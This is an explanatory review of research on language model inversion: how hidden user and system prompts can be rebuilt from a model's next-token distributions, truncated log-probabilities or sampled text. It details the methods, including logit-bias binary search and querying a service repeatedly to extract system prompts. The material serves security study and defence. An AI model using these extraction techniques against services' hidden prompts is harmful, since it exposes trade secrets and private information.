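# How much of a prompt survives in a language model's next-token distributions and in its generated text

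## What does it mean to recover a prompt from a model's output?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In many products, the company puts its own hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Language model inversion is the attempt to recover a prompt from a model's output. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) set out the problem under that name. The problem matters for security because hidden prompts can contain trade secrets or private information. It is also of scientific interest because whatever someone can recover from an output, lucky guesses aside, must have been present in that output.

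### From prompt to next token

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, the Meta model that most inversion experiments target, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and some newer models have more than 200,000. For an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and only five tokens could come next.

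The network first condenses the whole prompt into a hidden state, a list of numbers. Real models use thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, (2, 1). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per token, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. "Paris" has the row (2, 1), so its logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

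| Token | Matrix row | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.829 | −0.187 |
| the | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.112 | −2.187 |
| a | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.041 | −3.187 |
| London | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.015 | −4.187 |
| banana | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.002 | −6.187 |

The probability column is the next-token distribution. Interfaces usually report the last column, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. These differ from the logits by the same amount in every row, here 5.187, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues use this constant difference for another purpose in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*.

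Next the software picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely one, "Paris". Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance of "Paris" falls from 83% to 67%, and that of "banana" rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the model computes a new hidden state and a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete.

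If the prompt changes to "The largest city in France is" and the hidden state moves slightly, to (2, 0.8), the five probabilities become 0.819, 0.111, 0.050, 0.018 and 0.002. Greedy decoding still gives "Paris", so a reader can distinguish the two prompts by the distribution but not by that one token. A reader who also knows the matrix can work out the hidden state from the distribution, because the gap between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "the" equals its first number, and the gap between those of "the" and "a" equals its second.

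At any single step, the chosen token can carry no more information about the prompt than the distribution it came from, and it usually carries much less. A long text may still reveal more than one distribution, because the model uses the prompt again at every step, and a detail of the prompt that barely affects the first distribution may influence the twentieth word.

### What an observer gets to see

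The fullest access is to one complete next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers who run a model on their own machines have this access, but customers of a commercial service almost never do.

Some services return top-*k* log-probabilities, which cover only the *k* most likely tokens. With *k* = 2, an observer of the example would see the rows for "Paris" and "the" but nothing about the tail, the many tokens of very low probability. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens each. The values are also slightly noisy, because other requests that the provider processes in the same batch can shift them.

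Some newer models restrict access to log-probabilities or no longer return them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why they were missing and learned that Gemini 3 models omit them by design. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that support varied across the GPT-5 series. Some models returned only an error about reasoning models. Others returned log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and sometimes failed when a user requested more than one alternative token.

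Users can still recover the distribution from a service that shows only text if it lets them set a logit bias, a number added to one token's logit before the next token is chosen. In the example, "banana" overtakes "Paris" once its bias passes 6, the gap between their logits. Morris and colleagues find this threshold for each token by binary search, then compute the full distribution from the thresholds. This takes a number of queries equal to the vocabulary size times the bits of precision wanted.

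An observer may also collect distributions from several generation steps, as Nazir and colleagues do, or may have only generated text, in which case the amount of text matters. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that an attacker trying to recover a user's prompt sees a single output, while one trying to recover a system prompt can collect many by querying the service repeatedly. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, assume many outputs in both cases, typically 64. For a user's prompt, they run the same prompt repeatedly with sampling. One of their examples asks which of three energy sources is nonrenewable. All three printed answers say coal, but each explains it in different words, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such differences help an inverter. For a system prompt, they append ordinary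 questions, so that each output answers a different question under the same hidden instructions.

### How an inverter works

An inverter is a second model that takes one of these kinds of output and writes out a guess at the prompt. The model under attack is the target model. Building an inverter goes roughly like this:

1. Gather a large collection of prompts.
2. Run each one through the target model and record the output, whether distributions or text.
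3. Train the inverter on the resulting pairs, adjusting it so that, given an output, it assigns a high probability to the prompt behind it.
4. Test it on outputs from prompts that were not in the training set.

The target model stays unchanged. Three inverters recur in this literature. L2T, from Morris and colleagues, takes one full distribution as input; output2prompt, from Zhang and colleagues, takes many sampled texts; and PILS, from Nazir and colleagues, takes compressed distributions from many steps. All three start from T5-base, a text-to-text model with about 220 million parameters that Google had already trained on ordinary text.

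*Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a successful recovery. The hidden prompt was "Tell me about a time you felt afraid". Llama 2 Chat replied that it was just an AI without personal experiences or emotions, including fear. The inverter recovered the prompt word for word, without anyone asking the target model to repeat its instructions. Asking the model to do that is a form of jailbreaking, a separate attack that inversion papers use as a baseline.

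Definitions of success differ. *PTP* (2026) defines the task as finding a prompt that the target model would map to the observed response, even if it isn't the one somebody typed. Under that definition, either of the two questions about France would be a correct answer for "Paris". The other inverters try to recover the original prompt, and only that stricter goal is relevant to how much of a prompt survives.

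An inverter learns about prompts as well as outputs, which complicates the stricter aim. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given an output is proportional to how likely the prompt was to produce that output times how common the prompt is. An inverter trained on two million instructions learns a good deal about which prompts are common. Many instructions begin "What are the" or end in a list of options, and a guess that follows such patterns will match part of the true prompt even if the output contains no information about it.

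The closest thing to a measurement of this guesswork is a small-scale run in which Morris and colleagues gave their inverter only the highest probability and set every other entry to a floor value. Its guesses still earned a token F1 (a measure of shared tokens, defined below) of 17 out of 100. Giving it the top ten probabilities did not change the score, which suggests that most of those 17 points came from stock phrasing. Even the single-probability input held some information, though, because the position of the top entry identifies the most likely next token. The guesses from Morris and colleagues' inverter are also habitual in length. On a set of prompts that averaged 17.9 tokens and were unlike its training data, its guesses averaged 39.5.

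A raw recovery score reflects both information in the output and patterns the inverter had already learned. Those patterns account for a smaller share of the score on names, numbers and unusual wording than on stock openings.

### Scoring a guess

Four measures recur in the papers, and one published pair is enough to show how they work. Among the guesses that Morris and colleagues print is this one:

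- True prompt: "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?"
- Rebuilt prompt: "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?"

Exact match is the share of prompts that an inverter rebuilds word for word. This one fails, so it counts 0.

Token F1 measures how many tokens the guess and the true prompt have in common, regardless of order. Precision is the fraction of the guess's tokens that appear in the true prompt, recall is the fraction of the true prompt's tokens that appear in the guess, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If we count whole words and ignore punctuation, the true prompt has 9 words, the guess has 11, and they have 8 in common. Precision is 8/11, recall is 8/9, and F1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 11) = 0.80. The published scores count tokens instead of words, and a tokenizer may split "sit-and-go" into several pieces, so the published figure for this pair would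 differ a little.

BLEU also rewards word order. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced it to compare machine translations with human ones. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of the guess's runs that also occur in the reference text. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it, so "the the the the" cannot score well. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, times a penalty if the guess is too short. In the poker pair the shares are 8/11, 6/10, 4/9 and 3/8. Their geometric mean is 0.52, and there is no penalty because the guess is longer than the original. Inversion papers multiply BLEU by 100, so they would report 52. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to agree with human judges only over a whole test set and warned that scores for single sentences can differ from human judgments, so an average over hundreds of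 prompts is more reliable than this one score.

Embedding cosine similarity is meant to measure how close two prompts are in meaning. A separate model converts each prompt into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The papers by Morris and Zhang use OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as that model. Scores tend to be high regardless of the guess, so Nazir and colleagues omit the measure.

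Word overlap can be a poor measure of how closely a recovered prompt matches the meaning of the original. For example, when the true prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", output2prompt produced "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?"

| Pair | Exact match | F1 by words | BLEU by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker tournament | 0 | 0.80 | 52 |
| Japanese sea god | 0 | 0.67 | 41 |

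The second guess asks practically the same question as the original, while the first asks about a different kind of tournament, so F1 and BLEU both rank them in the wrong order if meaning is what counts. Zhang and colleagues favour cosine similarity because someone who wants to clone an app needs only a prompt that does the same job. The poker pair also bears on what an output encodes. Its F1 of 0.80 doesn't show that the guess lost "sit-and-go", the one detail that set this prompt apart, and replaced it with the best-known variety of poker, which an inverter could plausibly supply from its training alone.

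### The prompts in the experiments

Most results come from a handful of prompt collections. Instructions-2M, which Morris and colleagues assembled from about a dozen existing sets, supplies the training data for L2T and PILS, a 30,000-prompt sample for output2prompt, and held-out prompts for testing. It holds 2.33 million prompts, although the code library vec2text links to it under the name "one-million-instructions". About 1.8 million of the prompts come from one source, LaMini, so the prompts this literature treats as typical are largely those typical of LaMini.

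Alpaca Code consists of short programming requests and is used to test performance on unfamiliar material. The similarly named Alpaca set is part of Instructions-2M, so it is not unfamiliar. Anthropic HH contains prompts that people wrote while Anthropic was collecting data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of these prompts are toxic, and the set differs even more from the training data than Alpaca Code does.

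The collections of system prompts are smaller or artificial. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 26,000 system prompts, called Synthetic GPTs, from the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. Two collections of real prompts are much smaller. Real GPTs, which Nazir and colleagues call Store, has 79 prompts from GPT Store apps, and Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts has 153 that tell a model to play a given role. Both teams set aside 50 prompts from each of these two for fine-tuning, which leaves 29 and 103 for testing.

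## How much of a prompt can be rebuilt from one full next-token distribution?

Before 2023, researchers had rebuilt inputs from the outputs of image classifiers and from text embeddings (vectors that summarize a passage). Morris and colleagues were the first to try this with a language model's next-token distribution. Their inverter, L2T, rebuilt 23.4% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, using the distribution for the first token after each prompt.

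Some distributions clearly show the subject of the prompt. Morris and colleagues list the tokens to which Llama 2 gave high probability relative to how common each token is in general. After a prompt about who painted the Mona Lisa, these include "Leon", "Vincent", "Madonna" and "Renaissance". After a prompt asking whether two questions about diet soda mean the same thing, the listed tokens are mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "but", "unless" and "because", and none relates to soda. If that distribution holds a trace of its subject, it must be in small differences spread over many tokens, which a person can't interpret but a trained network might.

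### From 32,000 numbers to a prompt

The encoder of T5, the text-to-text model inside L2T, expects a sequence of vectors with 768 numbers each, normally one vector per token of text. Llama 2's distribution is a single vector of 32,000 numbers. L2T converts one into the other and then generates a guess:

1. It takes the logarithm of every probability.
2. It cuts the result into pieces of 768 numbers. Since 32,000 ÷ 768 is about 41.7, this makes 42 pieces, and zeros fill up the last one.
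3. It passes each piece through its own small neural network, which outputs another 768 numbers.
4. It feeds the 42 resulting vectors to the encoder as though they were a text of 42 tokens.
5. The decoder generates the prompt one token at a time, using the encoder's output at every step.

The pieces follow the order of the vocabulary list, so the tokens in one piece may have nothing in common except neighbouring ID numbers. The input also doesn't label each number with its token, so L2T has to learn the matching from examples. Morris and colleagues suggest that a future inverter could receive each probability together with a representation of its token.

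For training, they ran the target model on the 2.33 million prompts of Instructions-2M, with a limit of 64 tokens. They held back 1% of the prompts for testing and trained on the rest for 100 epochs. Storing ten million next-token distributions at 32-bit precision takes 1.28 terabytes.

### How much L2T recovers

On the held-out prompts, L2T's guesses for Llama 2 Chat had a BLEU of 58.3, a token F1 of 75.8 and an exact match rate of 23.4%. The exact match rate has a standard error of 2.7 points, which implies a test of only about 250 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 18% and 29%.

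These scores belong to a version of L2T optimized for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues call it L2T++ and list it separately from the plain version, which did worse:

| Inverter (target: Llama 2 Chat) | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Exact match, Alpaca Code | Exact match, Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T, plain | 51.7 | 70.9 | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| L2T++ | 58.3 | 75.8 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
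| PILS, one step | 55.3 | 72.9 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |

Cruder methods recovered much less. Morris and colleagues showed GPT-4 three solved examples and the 100 most likely tokens for a hidden prompt, and its guesses had a token F1 of 25.4. The best of 20 jailbreak strings reached 32.9 on the same chat model. Neither method recovered any prompt exactly. The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because L2T saw all 32,000 entries of the distribution rather than 100.

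Morris and colleagues also print seven randomly chosen guesses, two of which are perfect. One of these recovers a prompt asking whether the sentence "They was playing soccer in the park" is grammatical, including the error. Knowing stock phrasing could be enough to guess the question around that sentence, but probably not the sentence itself.

Exact match drops sharply on prompts unlike the training data, to 8.2% on the programming requests in Alpaca Code and 6.6% on Anthropic HH. On Alpaca Code, token F1 is 73.9, only two points lower than on prompts like the training data, so the inverter still finds most of the right tokens but rarely gets the whole prompt right. On Anthropic HH, token F1 falls to 54.2 and BLEU to 25.6.

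L2T's scores fall on Anthropic HH partly because its guesses there averaged more than twice as long as the true prompts. At those lengths, even a guess that contained every token of the prompt would have an F1 of only 62 and couldn't be an exact match. So the lower scores don't show that the distributions contained less information about the prompts.

### What changes the score

To find out what L2T depends on, Morris and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. They ran these tests on a smaller scale, with one million training examples, prompts of at most 16 tokens and 40 passes through the data. The target was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the inverter was T5-small, which has 60 million parameters. The scores can be compared with each other but not with the Llama 2 results.

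| Change | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 with 117 million parameters) | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| Project the whole vector to a smaller size | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Use raw logits instead of log-probabilities | 29.9 | 51.1 |
| Use 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 39.7 | 61.3 |
| Inverter with 220 million parameters | 44.5 | 65.4 |
| Inverter with 738 million parameters | 47.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-2 with 355 million parameters | 38.4 | 59.8 |
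| GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters | 39.2 | 60.0 |

Shrinking the long vector with one learned projection before feeding it to T5, instead of splitting it into pieces, made recovery much worse. Token F1 was 15.5, slightly below the 17 that an inverter scored when given only the highest probability, so the projected version got almost nothing from the distribution beyond stock phrasing. Morris and colleagues conclude that the projection discards significant information, but a later result, described below, makes that explanation less certain.

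Log-probabilities can be computed from logits, so logits contain at least as much information about the prompt. But L2T scored almost nine BLEU points lower when given logits instead of log-probabilities. The lower score must come from how well L2T learned to use logits, not from missing information.

Storing distributions at full precision instead of as 16-bit numbers added 1.2 BLEU points, which is less than the standard error of either score (1.5). Morris and colleagues infer that 16-bit storage loses little. Their inference covers only information that a small inverter could use, so later digits might still hold details of the prompt that it could not recover.

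**Inverter size.** Given the same distributions, increasing the inverter from 60 million to 220 million parameters added 6 BLEU points, and increasing it to 738 million added another 3.3. Either the larger inverters extracted information that the smaller ones missed, or they made better guesses because a larger T5 starts out with more knowledge of ordinary language. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Morris and colleagues tested nothing larger and didn't estimate where the gains would end.

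Morris and colleagues also tried to improve the inverter by letting it correct its own guesses, an approach that had worked on text embeddings. The new inverter received the hidden prompt's distribution, a first guess at the prompt, and the distribution that guess produces. In principle, the difference between the two distributions shows what is wrong with the guess. On the base version of Llama 2, the original inverter scored 59.2 BLEU, while the new one scored 58.7 after one round of correction and 56.4 after five. The researchers suggest that most guesses in the training data may have been too poor for the inverter to learn how to fix a nearly correct one.

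Inversion worked about equally well on all four sizes of GPT-2. Their scores were within one BLEU point of each other, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that more layers make inversion harder. The hidden state also grows from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 1,600 in the largest, so the larger models could carry more information about the prompt. They may not do so, or a 60-million-parameter inverter may be unable to use the extra information. The prompts were at most 16 tokens long, which makes them a weak test of the difference.

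Two models may encode the same amount of information about a prompt in different ways. Morris and colleagues tested the inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on larger versions of the model. Token F1 on Instructions-2M fell from 75.8 to 43.6 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 43.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. To recover prompts well, an attacker needs training examples from the model that produced the distribution.

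### A check with a different inverter

PILS, a 2025 method by Nazir and colleagues, normally rebuilds the prompt from the distributions at many generation steps, but they also trained a version that receives only the first. Before rebuilding the prompt, this version compresses the distribution to about as many numbers as the hidden state has. In principle the compression loses nothing, so this version has the same information as L2T.

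PILS rebuilt 24.3% of the held-out prompts exactly, compared with 23.4% for L2T++ and 17.0% for plain L2T. Its BLEU and token F1 scores fall between theirs. On unfamiliar prompts it performs about as well as plain L2T and worse than L2T++. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS has a slight edge over plain L2T because its compressed input is a simpler function of the hidden state. The similarity of the results makes it unlikely that L2T is limited by cutting the vector into 42 arbitrary pieces. The results are not fully independent, because both inverters start from T5-base and are trained on the same prompts, and Morris is an author of both papers.

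An inverter can recover prompts even from a small input. With one generation step, PILS passes its compressed vector through a small network and gives T5's encoder a single vector of 768 numbers, compared with 42 vectors in L2T, and it still rebuilds a quarter of the prompts. The projection that Morris and colleagues tested failed, perhaps because the inverter couldn't learn a good way to shrink the raw vector, although the two experiments also differed in target and inverter size.

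The amount of training data mattered much more than the choice between these designs. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* retrained L2T on Llama 2 Chat with less data, using 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections, most of which also contribute to Instructions-2M. BLEU averaged 21.5 and exact match 0.05%. The target model was the same, but the test prompts were different, and some of the collections are harder than others.

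### Newer target models

All of these figures come from Llama 2 and GPT-2. No published scores appear to exist for a trained inverter that takes one full distribution from a more recent model. Nazir and colleagues tested Llama 3, but only with 16 or more generation steps. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tests newer models using generated text, and *PTP* also works from the model's response.

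For trained inverters, the closest evidence comes from a model's hidden states rather than its next-token distributions. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) took the hidden state at the last token of a passage, usually from a middle layer, and trained a small adapter to convert it into inputs for a second language model. That model then generated a reconstruction of the passage. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, the method recovered roughly half the tokens. Its ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score between 0 and 1, was 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Gemma 7B.

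These scores suggest that single vectors in somewhat newer models still hold a good deal of the preceding text, but they don't measure how much of it reaches the output. A model computes its next-token distribution from the last layer's hidden state, and a middle layer may hold details that are missing from the last.

Zhao and colleagues also found little benefit from a larger decoder. With Mistral as the target, a decoder with 3 billion parameters scored 0.52 and one with 72 billion scored 0.51. They trained only the adapter in these runs and froze the decoder, whereas Morris and colleagues trained the whole inverter. This difference may explain why size helped L2T.

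The newest models targeted using their actual output distributions appear to be two Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) inverted them with a search algorithm called SODA instead of a trained inverter. SODA needs the target model's weights and the length of the prompt. It starts with an even blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary at every position. It runs the model on these blends, measures how far the resulting distribution is from the observed one, and uses the gradient to adjust each blend to reduce the gap. At every step it also takes the leading token from each blend and checks whether those tokens reproduce the observed distribution. The search continues until they do, or for up to 100,000 steps, with occasional restarts.

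Skapars and colleagues tested SODA mainly on strings of random tokens. The table shows the share that it rebuilt exactly:

| Target model | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 99.4% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 97.3% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 98.9% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 87.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 74.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

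The smallest and largest versions of GPT-2 are about equally easy to invert, as Morris and colleagues also found with an entirely different method. The Qwen models are harder to invert, which Skapars and colleagues attribute more to vocabulary size than to parameter count. Qwen 2.5 has about 152,000 tokens, three times as many as GPT-2, so the search has far more candidates for every position.

### Why these scores are a lower bound

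An inverter's score is a lower bound on how much information about the prompt the distribution contains. L2T and one-step PILS show that for about a quarter of familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat, one distribution and some knowledge of what people usually ask are enough to identify the prompt exactly. For the other three quarters, the scores don't show whether the missing details never reached the distribution or the inverter failed to extract them. The effects of training data, inverter size and input format all suggest that the inverter often fails to extract details that are there.

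Skapars and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They gave each method one full next-token distribution, produced by a string of one to ten random tokens. SODA rebuilt 79.5% of the strings exactly, while an inverter built like L2T and trained on 400,000 random strings rebuilt 3.9%.

The gap overstates what a better trained inverter could gain on ordinary prompts. SODA had the target's weights, the string's length and up to 100,000 attempts. Random strings are also especially hard for a trained inverter, because T5's knowledge of English doesn't help with them. SODA also did better on natural text of the same lengths, rebuilding 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit comments.

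Random strings are a useful test because nobody can guess them from knowledge of common prompts, which also makes them hard to recover. TinyStories-33M has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one string of seven tokens takes 7 × log₂ 50,257, or about 109 bits of information. SODA recovered every token of 86.7% of such strings from the distribution for a single next token, the model's weights and the length of the string.

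In checks on strings of up to five tokens, Skapars and colleagues never found a wrong string that reproduced the full distribution. SODA's failures on longer strings don't show that a wrong string can do so at those lengths. If none can at ten tokens either, SODA missed strings of that length because its search ran out of time.

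## How much is lost when only the most likely tokens are shown?

L2T and SODA both used a complete next-token distribution. Commercial services that return log-probabilities usually give at most 20 per generated token, which leaves out the rest of the distribution. Morris and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of cutoff by training inverters on shortened distributions. BLEU fell by almost half when they kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens. When they kept ten, it fell to about the score that stock phrasing alone would get.

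### Training on the top *k* probabilities

In each run, Morris and colleagues kept the *k* highest probabilities of every distribution, set the rest to the minimum value, and trained a new inverter on the results. They tested it on other distributions cut the same way. These runs were part of the same small-scale tests as the comparison of inverter sizes. The last column below shows what share of the BLEU improvement from *k* = 1 to the full distribution each run achieved.

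| Probabilities kept (*k*) | BLEU | Token F1 | Share of BLEU improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 0% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 0% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 | 77% |
| 32,000 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 100% |

The 1,000 most likely tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, but they give the inverter only half of the improvement. The other half comes from the remaining tokens, which the model would hardly ever generate.

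The target model was almost certainly the smallest GPT-2, because the scores in the last row match those of Morris and colleagues' baseline run on that model, down to the standard errors. The last row is labeled 32,000, which they describe as the size of Llama 2's vocabulary, but GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Either the label is wrong, or that run left out about 18,000 tokens.

The scores for *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 are also identical down to the standard errors, as if neither inverter had used its input. Ten tokens with their probabilities must hold more information than one, so the identical scores probably reflect a failure to learn from such sparse inputs.

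A general-purpose model can recover a little of a prompt from a short list of likely next tokens. GPT-4 reached a token F1 of 25.4 on prompts to Llama 2 Chat, using the 100 most likely tokens, adjusted for how common each is in general. GPT-3.5 scored 19.4 from the same lists. With the base version of Llama 2, both scored about 18.5. GPT-4 did best on programming requests to the chat model (29.8) and worst on Anthropic HH prompts to the same model (17.5).

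One of the solved examples that Morris and colleagues gave the two models suggests what such a list can reveal. In the prompt, a dancer poses on a basketball court, and the question is whether it follows that the dancer is outside. The highest-scoring tokens include "whether", "conclus", "definit" and "unless", and "outside" appears much further down. None of the listed tokens relates to dancing or basketball. A reader could work out that the question was whether a conclusion follows, but not what the scene was.

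### Traces of the prompt in the tail

Morris and colleagues ran a separate experiment to show that a prompt leaves traces among unlikely tokens. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 replace one of the first ten words in each with a close synonym. They then ran both versions through the base Llama 2 model and compared the next-token distributions at increasing distances from the changed word.

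They compared the distributions in two ways. One was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions *p* and *q* is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. Each term is weighted by the token's probability in *p*, so likely tokens dominate the sum. In the France example, if "banana" doubles from 0.002 to 0.004 at the expense of "Paris", the KL divergence is about 0.0006. If "the" doubles instead, from 0.112 to 0.224, it is about 0.043, or 70 times as large.

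The other measure was the number of bits that differ when a computer stores both distributions as 16-bit numbers. This count gives an unlikely token such as "banana" as much weight as a likely one such as "the".

Farther from the changed word, the KL divergence faded toward zero, but many bits still differed. So the swap had almost no effect on which word the model would produce, but the distribution as a whole still depended on it. The number of differing bits may exaggerate how much information remained. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a change in one likely token's probability slightly alters every other entry, and a single small shift can change thousands of bits. The experiment also doesn't test whether anyone could tell from the bits which word had changed.

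To see which entries an inverter relies on, Morris and colleagues kept only *k* entries in each of Llama 2's distributions and replaced the rest with the mean value. They kept the *k* largest, the *k* smallest or a random *k*, for values of *k* from 1 up to the whole vocabulary. The largest entries were the most useful, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than a random selection. In all three cases, recovery was poor unless almost every entry was kept.

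They also tested whether a provider could protect prompts by changing how its model samples. One common setting, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Another keeps a fixed number of top tokens. The inverter needed almost the entire distribution to do well under both settings. It also did worse at temperatures above or below 1.

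The inverter did worse when the temperature changed, even though changing the temperature destroys almost no information. At a temperature of 1.5, the gap between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "the" shrinks from 2 to 1.33, but multiplying every gap by 1.5 restores the original distribution, apart from rounding errors. The inverter did worse because it had trained on distributions at a temperature of 1 and nobody undid the change. Redacted distributions were also unlike its training data, so a lower score on either test doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. The top-*k* runs avoid this problem because Morris and colleagues trained a new inverter for each value of *k*.

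An observer who sees only sampled text can't easily measure the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The observer can estimate a distribution by sampling the next token many times and counting the results, but a token with a probability of one in a million will appear about once in a million samples. Morris and colleagues found that prompts rebuilt from such counts were worse than prompts rebuilt by measuring each token's probability directly with the same number of queries.

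### How many entries are enough?

The entries in a distribution depend on one another, so an inverter may need only some of them, although the top-*k* runs suggest that it needs nearly all. Nazir and colleagues prove that about as many entries as the hidden state has numbers are enough to work out the rest. In the France example, "Paris", "the" and "a" were enough to determine the hidden state, so a reader who knows the matrix learns nothing more from the entries for "London" and "banana".

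The hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so in principle 1,000 log-probabilities are enough to reconstruct it, and 10,000 are far more than enough. 10,000 would be enough even for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The gap of 7.8 BLEU points between *k* = 10,000 and the full distribution therefore mostly reflects L2T's limited ability to use its input rather than information missing from the top 10,000 tokens.

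The case is weaker at *k* = 1,000. Morris and colleagues stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, and the top tokens' rows in the matrix may be similar. If they are, small rounding errors can become large errors in the reconstructed hidden state.

L2T probably has trouble because the top 1,000 tokens differ from prompt to prompt. To recover the hidden state, it would in effect have to solve a different set of equations each time, without access to the matrix. PILS avoids this by using the same randomly chosen tokens for every prompt, with 100 more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions.

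With *k* = 10, the ten values shown can't determine the 768 unknowns in the hidden state. Every missing token must be less likely than the tenth, which narrows the possibilities, but most of the hidden state remains unknown.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of how many entries are kept from the effect of which ones are kept. They showed models that accept both images and text a computer-generated scene of coloured objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict properties of the object in question from different parts of the model's output at that step.

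The table gives probe accuracy for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The fixed sets contain the tokens that reached the highest logits anywhere in the training data, so they are the same for every image. In the top-20 row, the probe received only the 20 highest logits for each question, and the researchers set the rest to the lowest of those 20.

| What the probe received | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
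|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (best layer) | 85% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| Fixed set, twice the size of the one below | 85% | 98% | 71% | 81% |
| Fixed set of about 30 to 40 logits | 84% | 87% | 62% | 73% |
| Top 20 for each question | 48% | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| Guessing at random | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

A few dozen logits revealed the object's colour almost as well as the hidden state did. Reconstructing a hidden state takes hundreds or thousands of entries, but colour is only one of the many things it encodes. The top 20 logits revealed much less than the few dozen, despite being only slightly fewer, perhaps partly because the top 20 change from one question to the next. They may also be mostly variants of "yes" and "no", which reveal less about colour. A probe given only about a dozen such variants identified the colour 36% of the time.

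Still, the top 20 did better than guessing on all four properties. Fedzechkina and colleagues could also predict properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the material of an object described only by its colour and shape. In two tasks they examined more closely, probes did better than chance after training on only 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000. Details of other objects in the scene were harder to recover. For the number of background objects, the average error was 1.55 with the top 20, compared with 0.60 for the hidden state and 2.00 for guessing.

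The probes show that a short list of top tokens can hold usable details of the input beyond the answer itself. The inverter that Morris and colleagues trained on ten probabilities did not recover such details. However, choosing among eight colours is far easier than rebuilding a sentence, and the original inputs here were images.

### What commercial services show in late 2026

In 2023, Morris and colleagues described a well-known service that returned the top five log-probabilities. By 2026, according to Fedzechkina and colleagues, Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models returned the top 20. They add that vLLM, a popular program for running models on one's own servers, can return any number.

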